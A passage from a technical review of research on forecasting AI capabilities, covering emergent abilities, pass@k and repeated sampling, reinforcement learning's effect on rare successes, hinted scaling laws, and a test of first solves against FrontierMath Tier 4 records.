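where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants that they fitted to the data. The formula follows from the scaling law for loss, on the assumption that the loss on every token of the answer shrinks towards zero at the same speed. Each time the model grows by a given factor, the logarithm of its success rate moves a fixed proportion of the way to zero. Suppose a tenfold increase in size halves that logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. A success rate of 0.1%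 then becomes 3.2%, and further tenfold increases take it to 18% and 42%.

"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" predicts the results of the largest model in each of two series from those of the smaller models. The models have 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the predicted success rate for the largest model in one series was 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. This relative error of 0.05%, which is the paper's headline result, was the smallest of four. The others were about 2%, 3% and 19%.

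The forecasts didn't extrapolate far. The model they predicted was only 1.6 times larger than the largest model used in the fit, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train. It solved no more than 6% of any test. The experiment therefore confirmed that rare successes grow predictably at first, but it didn't test whether the same curve leads to reliable success.

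The method has two other limits. Like Burnham's argument, it requires a task on which random guessing scores zero, and some tasks don't fit the curve. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula. Data for the other three were incomplete because the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the five accelerating tasks after seeing the results rather than forecasting them. Someone who extended the formula from the early successes on these tasks would have expected reliable success too late.

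The acceleration also weakens the explanation that jumps occur because tasks have many steps. Hu and colleagues proved that if the success rate on each step follows their formula, the success rate on the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggested instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. They tested this idea only by showing that it fit the curves more closely.

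Snell and colleagues studied the harder case in which every available model still scores at chance. They trained small models further on examples of the task (finetuning) and found that the finetuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage, and earlier still with more examples. They fitted this relationship and extended it back to the handful of examples a prompt can hold to estimate when models would begin to succeed without finetuning.

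They fitted the curves to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and checked the forecasts against the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions. On MMLU, they could predict where the rise would start using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, but only 2.3 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K forecasts were also inconsistent, with one failure between two successes.

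Their method predicts where the rise begins but gives little indication of how high it will go. For APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, they predicted that Meta's Llama 2 family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so the experiment could not test the forecast.

Snell and colleagues predicted the performance of models trained with up to four times as much compute. They compared this with the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 on tasks where smaller models already scored above chance. The contrast gives some support to forecasters who watch for first solves, because they can extend a trend much further once successes are frequent enough to measure.

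Ordinary average scores can also predict a jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three underlying dimensions of ability accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues used these dimensions instead of training compute to predict scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent.

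When Ruan and colleagues compared many models, the apparent jumps turned into smooth S-shaped curves. Earlier studies had often compared about five models spread over a huge range of scale, which can make a steep curve look like a break. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and predicted the performance of stronger ones with much less error than a forecast from training compute. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions later held up on 20 models released by September, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

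For these four tasks, average scores on other tests could be used to forecast the jumps, so tracking first solves was unnecessary. But the forecasts depended on some weaker models scoring slightly above chance on the target task, so they would be harder to make for a task that no model had ever solved.

### A smooth measure can lose its link to the score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a limit to the original argument, which Schaeffer had made with other co-authors. The paper traces each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among all possible text. It then compares that probability with those of the wrong options on offer, and finally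 awards a point if the correct option ranks first.

Much of the difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores comes from the comparison with wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-choice question answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.5. Forecasting the score therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of both the correct and the wrong options will change with scale.

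On a set of hard science questions called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of questions. When the metric also took the wrong options into account, the share of questions with such a high correlation fell to about 40%. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which had made the LaMDA jumps disappear in 2023, didn't restore the correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options. A metric can therefore smooth out a jump without making the task more predictable.

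This problem only affects multiple-choice tests. FrontierMath and most other benchmarks used to count first solves require open answers, so the effect doesn't directly apply to them.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has confirmed that loss alone is an unreliable guide to performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret or improved suddenly. The pattern for a single task could also change with the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, for example, showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, though both were well controlled.

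In December 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reported the opposite, that a simple law relating benchmark accuracy directly to training compute works well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests that both findings can be right, because simple laws often hold in controlled conditions but frequently break in practice due to noisy metrics, emergent abilities and differences in how developers train their models. The public record of first solves does not come from controlled conditions, since it mixes models from many companies.

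Some forecasters have stopped looking for a single formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of open models to extrapolate their results. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. A lower average error is useful for forecasting routine progress, but it can hide errors on the few tasks where performance jumps.

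In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that differs from those of both sides in the mirage debate. They trained models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting values and other chance elements of training. On some tasks the results split into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing. As model size increased, the proportion that succeeded changed gradually. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the probability of success had risen smoothly. The split also appeared under continuous measures of loss, so strict scoring could not have caused it.

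*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined how abilities emerge in models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task required. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. At least in these small models, some of the sudden changes were real changes inside the model rather than effects of the chosen metric.

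This adds a kind of luck that calculations based on repeated attempts leave out. A first solve may come from a lucky training run instead of a lucky attempt, and the model can then succeed every time while other models of the same size fail. Repeating the task on that model would suggest that models can now solve it reliably, although the next model might lack the ability.

Experiments with different random seeds also provide some of the best evidence that early successes can serve as a warning. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds can succeed at a scale well below the one at which most do. Someone who saw the first such success would know in advance what typical models would do at a larger scale. Estimating how far in advance would require many training runs, which are far too expensive at the size of today's leading models.

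### Partial credit through hints

The most successful attempt to forecast from scores near zero is *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which gives the model part of the answer to make benchmarks easier by degrees. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. With no hint, the test is the original benchmark.

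Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored near zero without help. More help also had much the same effect as more scale. For example, models in the Delphi family scored near zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one curve to scale and hint level together, which let them use results from the easier versions to predict scores on the original test.

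They used the third kind of hint to predict the score of the largest Delphi model from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Their forecast was within three percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the standard law predicted nearly 100% when the true score was 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by three points.

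This is a large improvement on the fourfold reach of 2024, but the main comparison excluded benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero. Chance in training also affected the results. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one random seed at each size of Delphi model, the average error of their best method rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

They also ranked groups of seven weak models with almost the same scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, ranking the models by their loss on the reference solutions was slightly less accurate than ordering them at random. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, ranking by loss was better than random, but ranking by one hinted attempt per problem was more accurate. So even a continuous measure can fail to show which of two weak models is better.

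The same experiment compared average scores with pass@k, the share of questions a model solves at least once in k attempts. On the AIME problems, the two measures ranked the models in the same order for up to 50 attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rankings agreed fairly well at five attempts but hardly at all at 50, so the models that solved the most questions at least once were not reliably the ones with the best averages. First solves may therefore contain information that averages lack, but the experiment did not follow later models to find out which ranking was the better forecast.

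### Which signal comes first

These experiments measure lead in training compute, and they show the order of events most clearly. In the example with 20-token answers, most of the wrong tokens are gone before the first fully correct answer appears. In the hint experiments, models that almost never solve a problem alone already differ in how much help they need. Partial credit can therefore rise before the first solve, just as first solves come before a rise in the average, because it requires less of the model. Cyber security tests that count completed steps rely on this earlier signal. None of the experiments tracked individual tasks from a first solve to reliable success, so they provide no false-alarm rate for first solves and no lead time in months.

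The earlier signal also tends to be less specific. Loss on general text falls for almost every larger model, even when the score on a given task never rises sharply, so a forecaster who treated each fall as a warning would raise many false alarms. A first solve is rarer, and because it is a success on the task that matters, forecasters don't need a formula to relate it to that task. The most useful partial-credit measures are those that someone has already checked against the strict score, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with hints.

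Hints and answer probabilities also require a known solution. Researchers can use them on a benchmark that people have solved, even if no AI system has, but they can't show a model half of a proof that nobody has found. On an open mathematical problem, the first solution may be the earliest clear signal.

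## Experiments with repeated sampling: do rare successes become reliable?

If Burnham's argument is right, a language model's rare successes should become common. Researchers can test this by letting a model try the same benchmark problem thousands of times, training it further, and then checking how often it succeeds.

### How success grows with attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled 10,000 independent answers per problem on four benchmarks: the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH (the harder of the two), the formal proof set MiniF2F-MATH, and the programming contest set CodeContests. They sampled only 250 per problem on a fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, because each attempt to fix its real software bugs costs more.

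Pass@k rose on all five. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. But extra attempts helped much less than the average success rate would suggest, and METR's data imply the same. The last column of the table shows what pass@k would have been if all the tasks had been equally hard.

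| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Attempts (k) | Measured pass@k | Pass@k if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | about 100% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | about 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |

Brown and colleagues fitted most of their results with the curve

pass@k ≈ exp(−ak^(−b))

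where a and b are positive constants that differ between models and benchmarks. This is the formula that Hu and colleagues used for model size, with attempts in place of parameters. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite results, for example, would reach 70% after 2,500 attempts. The fit was poor in some cases, most obviously on the formal proofs.

When pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, was plotted against k on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. If a larger model does as well in one attempt as a smaller one does in 100, it should do about as well in 100 as the smaller one does in 10,000. This supports using a weaker model's pass@k to forecast a stronger model's pass@1. But the comparison covers models of different sizes rather than successive generations, and it matches total scores without checking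 whether both models solved the same problems.

### Why the curve has a long tail

The fitted curve is surprising because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single task with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential decline on individual MATH problems. They showed that a small number of tasks with very low success rates cause the slower decline across a whole benchmark.

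The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted follows roughly from how success rates are distributed across tasks. After k attempts at each task, a model has probably solved those with success rates well above 1/k and probably not those with rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with success rates below 1/k. Suppose that, for small x, the share of tasks with success rates below x is proportional to x^b. Setting x to 1/k makes the unsolved share proportional to k^(−b). When the unsolved share is small, it almost equals −log(pass@k), so −log(pass@k) is also roughly proportional to k^(−b), as in the fitted curve.

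For the exact version, let the density of success rates near zero be Cp^(b−1), where C is a constant. The average chance of failing k times is then

∫ (1 − p)^k · Cp^(b−1) dp ≈ CΓ(b)k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is known. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a benchmark that follows this power law must have such a tail of hard tasks.

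If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of tasks left unsolved. A model that leaves 40% of tasks unsolved after 100 attempts will leave 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. Roughly 20% of the tasks must then have success rates between 0.1% and 1%, and another 10% between 0.01% and 0.1%. A forecaster can see from the pass@k curve how many tasks are close to being solved reliably and how many are far from it. Pass@1 doesn't show this, because almost all of it comes from the easier tasks.

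### Predicting rare successes from few attempts

Measuring pass@10,000 takes 10,000 attempts per task, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it with fewer. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the usual method, extending a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%. Their method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each task. It also makes more attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes, since those determine the tail of the distribution.

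They checked the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem on sets of mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests. With an average of 100 attempts or fewer per problem, their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method still has trouble telling hard tasks from impossible ones. In one of their simulations, a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at half the tasks and can never solve the rest. Pass@k levels off at 50%, but a forecaster who spreads a small number of attempts evenly across the tasks will overestimate it, because a hard task can also produce a short run of failures.

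Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, varied the prompt instead of repeating it, to learn whether a model that behaves safely on a few hundred test prompts would misbehave on at least one of the many thousands it receives after release. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions. Extending the line gives the highest p to expect in a larger set of prompts.

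The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to estimate the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. They were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. However, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% when the larger set was exactly a hundred times the size of the test set. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, so false alarms were more common than misses.

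In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. They forecast whether some prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time. A rare success can therefore become reliable without new training if someone finds a better prompt, and a forecaster can partly anticipate this. But the method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and because it holds the model fixed, it can't forecast what a better model will do.

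### How training makes rare successes common

Developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to make a model's rare successes more frequent. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the model to make the correct ones more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others scores about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

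The success rate before training therefore matters a great deal. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get at least one correct answer in 57% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 1%, this falls to 8%, and at 0.1% to less than 1%. Rare successes here help produce later reliability as well as signal it, because the training algorithm uses them to improve the model.

The 2026 paper *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards, always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling, the model before this training solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so watching for such successes would have caught all 29 improvements. Its average success rate on these problems was 23.5%, so most were not very rare successes. But the test started from problems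 that training had fixed, so it can't show how many other occasional successes never became reliable.

Some rare successes disappear during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this to correct solutions being too rare to appear in the small groups of answers sampled for training. These solutions can become even rarer as the algorithm strengthens the model's answers to other problems.

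### Whether training extends what a model can solve

If training only makes a model more likely to solve problems it already solves occasionally, pass@k before training should show which problems it can learn to solve reliably. If training also teaches the model to solve problems it never solved before, a forecaster who relies on earlier successes will miss part of the gain.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds.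 On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

They also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on those problems and on 821 similar ones it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
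|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by five points. In two comparisons of which problems were solved, the trained model solved almost none that the original had not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of them.

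These results support using pass@k as a ceiling on later pass@1, but pass@k would have been a poor forecast of the actual value. Training closed only 31% of the gap between the original pass@1 and pass@256 on the new problems, and 68% on MATH500, an easier benchmark. After training, the model still could not reliably solve many of the problems it had been able to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern with six training algorithms.

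The ceiling also applies only to this kind of training. They tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, and its pass@k was well above the original model's at every k. A developer can therefore give a model abilities that its own earlier successes did not indicate, although the stronger model's successes might have.

### Disputes over the ceiling

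One reply is that many of the original models' rare successes were lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

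Guessing is a problem on the AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the original models' advantage in mathematics.

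Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on which problems developers use for training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems whose difficulty depended on the number of operations in the solution. The model had learned to solve problems with two to ten operations before reinforcement learning, and further training on these raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what it had learned, did raise pass@128 on harder problems. In that case, the earlier successes would have understated the later gain.

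Even then, the model seems to need earlier examples of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to chains of three to five problems, but only if the model had already seen examples with two. Knowing how to solve each problem separately was not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure to combine skills, with accuracy staying near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

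Later results are mixed. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. However, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that making an original model favour its most likely answers does not consistently reproduce the gain from training on AIME problems. This suggests that training does more than sharpen existing preferences, even if it rarely makes new problems solvable.

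Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's reach if the model would solve it given unlimited attempts. No experiment can show that a problem fails this test, and as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem. For a forecaster, the useful limit is the number of attempts that is practical to make. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, a test of 1,024 attempts before training would almost certainly have found no successes, whether or not the ability was new.

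### Pass@k against the average as a forecast

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether pass@k predicts a model's performance after reinforcement learning better than its average score does. They made many versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct by training each model on different sets of worked solutions or for different lengths of time. They measured each version's pass@1 and pass@64 on seven mathematics benchmarks, then applied reinforcement learning and measured pass@1 again.

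The table gives the rank correlation between each early measure and the versions' final pass@1. A correlation of 1 means the early measure ordered the versions perfectly.

| What differed between versions | Starting model | Early pass@1 | Early pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and length of training | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount and length of training | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of worked solutions | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 |
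| Choice of worked solutions | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 |

When the versions differed in their worked solutions, early pass@64 explained 92% of the variation in final scores for Llama, compared with 58% for early pass@1. For Mistral, the figures were 98% and 73%. Measuring rare successes therefore predicted later reliability better than measuring the average success rate. Training on short, easy solutions, for instance, raised pass@1 quickly but left less room for improvement afterwards.

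This is good evidence for Burnham's argument, though over a short horizon. The lead time was a single training run of up to five days, and all the versions compared came from the same starting model. Pass@64 also combined successes on many problems, so the result doesn't show that a single success is as predictive. Pass@64 wasn't always the best early measure, either. When the versions differed in the amount and length of training, the loss on unseen worked solutions ranked them about as well, and for Mistral it predicted the final scores more accurately. Kang and colleagues excluded a third model, Qwen3-4B, from the comparison because its versions all ended up with nearly the same score.

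### Faulty graders and tasks that stay at zero

With thousands of attempts, even a rare grading error can produce a false first solve. Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem with a wrong official answer. The smaller of their two Llama 3 models occasionally gave that answer and received credit, while the larger never did in 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. Graders also rejected correct solutions. Of 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct.

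Without an automatic grader, a rare success may go unnoticed. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best of three common methods for choosing one of the attempted answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer, for example, will almost never select a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts.

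A score of zero is hard to interpret even with a perfect grader. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each, although Gemma and Llama models solved some. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. If so, more attempts would have helped little, but different training data could have changed the result without any earlier success to signal it.

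Reinforcement learning can also stall when a model never succeeds at a task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a model that initially always failed at a task of finding paths through a network. Several methods designed to encourage exploration or give more detailed feedback did not help, but adding easier versions of the task to the training set did, and the model eventually solved the hard version. A forecaster who watched only the hard version would have seen no first solve before training began, but successes on the easier versions could have given a warning.

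*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar case with artificial problems designed to require strategies the model did not have. After training in stages, starting with partial credit, the model solved the whole family of problems. Its success rate stayed near zero for much of the training, then rose suddenly. Repeated sampling of the original model would not have predicted this jump, but the partial-credit score began to improve before it happened.

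## The FrontierMath record: problems ever solved against single-run scores

Kang and colleagues could predict how a model would perform after a few more days of training. FrontierMath allows a test over a longer period, because models from several companies have attempted its problems since late 2024. Epoch AI has periodically counted how many of the problems at least one model has solved.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The original version had 350 problems. Tiers 1–3 contained 300, ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Tier 4 added 50 research-level problems in 2025. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 as samples,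 and it reports scores on the remaining 290 and 48. Models may run Python code while working on a problem.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 in Tier 4 and their solutions. The public learned of OpenAI's funding only when the company announced a record score for its o3 model, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open.

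On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems that Epoch AI holds back than on those OpenAI can see, whereas training on the visible problems would be expected to have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 visible problems and 10 of the 20 held-back ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the others. On Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI holds back the solutions to 53 problems but not the problems themselves. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of those 53 and 52% of the rest. Neither the Tier 4 difference nor the Tiers 1–3 difference was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

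### Burnham's count in October 2025

Burnham's study for Epoch AI began with a finding from other benchmarks that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. If that held for FrontierMath, enough attempts would eventually solve every problem. To check, he made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. He meant to use the high reasoning setting, but a software bug caused the runs to use medium. OpenAI had also made 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web.

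| Attempts per problem | GPT-5, solved at least once | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

For both systems, each doubling added about one point less than the one before, whereas logarithmic growth would add the same number of points each time. Burnham extended that pattern and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, though he couldn't rule out a very slow rise that never stops.

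He also drew ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve a large share of the 125 with that many attempts, but ten is a small sample. If it could solve 30 of them, a random draw of ten would still miss all 30 about 6% of the time.

Burnham then pooled all 127 runs Epoch AI had and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. He sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web and some problems require adapting obscure published results. Otherwise the models had similar strengths, so a problem solved first by one model was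 usually solved by others too.

To estimate a ceiling, Burnham assumed that further attempts might add about one percentage point from GPT-5, six from ChatGPT Agent and six from all the other models together, with no two of them solving the same new problems. This brought the total to 70%. He set aside another 10% for problems with errors, a deliberately high figure since Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, and concluded that models at the time probably could not solve the remaining 20% or so.

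Epoch AI had projected that a model would score 70% in a single run in the first half of 2026. Burnham proposed checking, once that happened, how much of the gain came from the 57% of problems that models had already solved, which would indicate better reliability, and how much came from problems that no model had solved.

### Running the test on Tier 4

This test uses numbers from Epoch AI's announcements of several Tier 4 records. The table lists each record beside the last published count of problems ever solved. The October figures come from Epoch AI's comparison of three expensive models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score.

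| New record | Ever solved, last count before it | Solved in the record run | Already solved by some model | First solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 8 of 48 | 6 (13%) | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 9 (19%) | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 13 of 48 | 15 (31%) | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 17 of 48 | 18 (38%) | 17 | 1 |

GPT-5.4 Pro solved one new problem, and a cheaper setting of GPT-5.4 solved another in ten extra runs, which brought the total to 20. Since the earlier count was 17, some model must have solved an eighteenth problem in between.

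A first solve was a very good sign that the next record holder would solve the same problem. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that some model had solved before, but only 4 of the other 35. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of the 18 previously solved problems and 1 of the other 30. The average score doesn't show which problems a later model will solve, so in this respect the record supports Burnham's argument.

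Burnham's test gives a less clear answer. The record rose by six problems, from nine by Gemini 3 Pro to 15 by GPT-5.2 Pro. Models had already solved 13 problems, including all nine that Gemini solved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, and its other four were first solves. Two thirds of the rise therefore came from problems that no model had solved before, which Burnham would call a meaningful advance in capability. Only one of the three problems gained in the next rise was a first solve, so first solves account for five of the nine problems gained across both rises.

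A ceiling based on past successes can also be short-lived. The 13 problems that had ever been solved made up 27% of the tier, and the next record run scored above that.

The count of problems ever solved can also be used directly as a forecast of the next record. Two simple alternatives are to predict that the next record will equal the last one, or that it will rise by the same amount as last time.

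| Forecast of the next record, in problems | Gemini 3 Pro (actual: 9) | GPT-5.2 Pro (actual: 15) | GPT-5.4 Pro (actual: 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems ever solved, last count | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Last record | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Last record plus previous gain | – | 12 | 21 |

The ever-solved count gave the most accurate forecasts, with errors of zero, two and one. Using the last record as the forecast gave errors of three, six and three, and the trend was off by three in both of its forecasts. But the comparison favors the ever-solved count. A new record is by definition higher than the old one, so a forecast of no change must be too low, while the ever-solved count can never fall below the old record. Adding four problems to the last record would have given errors of one, two and one. Four was chosen with hindsight, but three data points are too few to distinguish such a rule from a real leading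 indicator.

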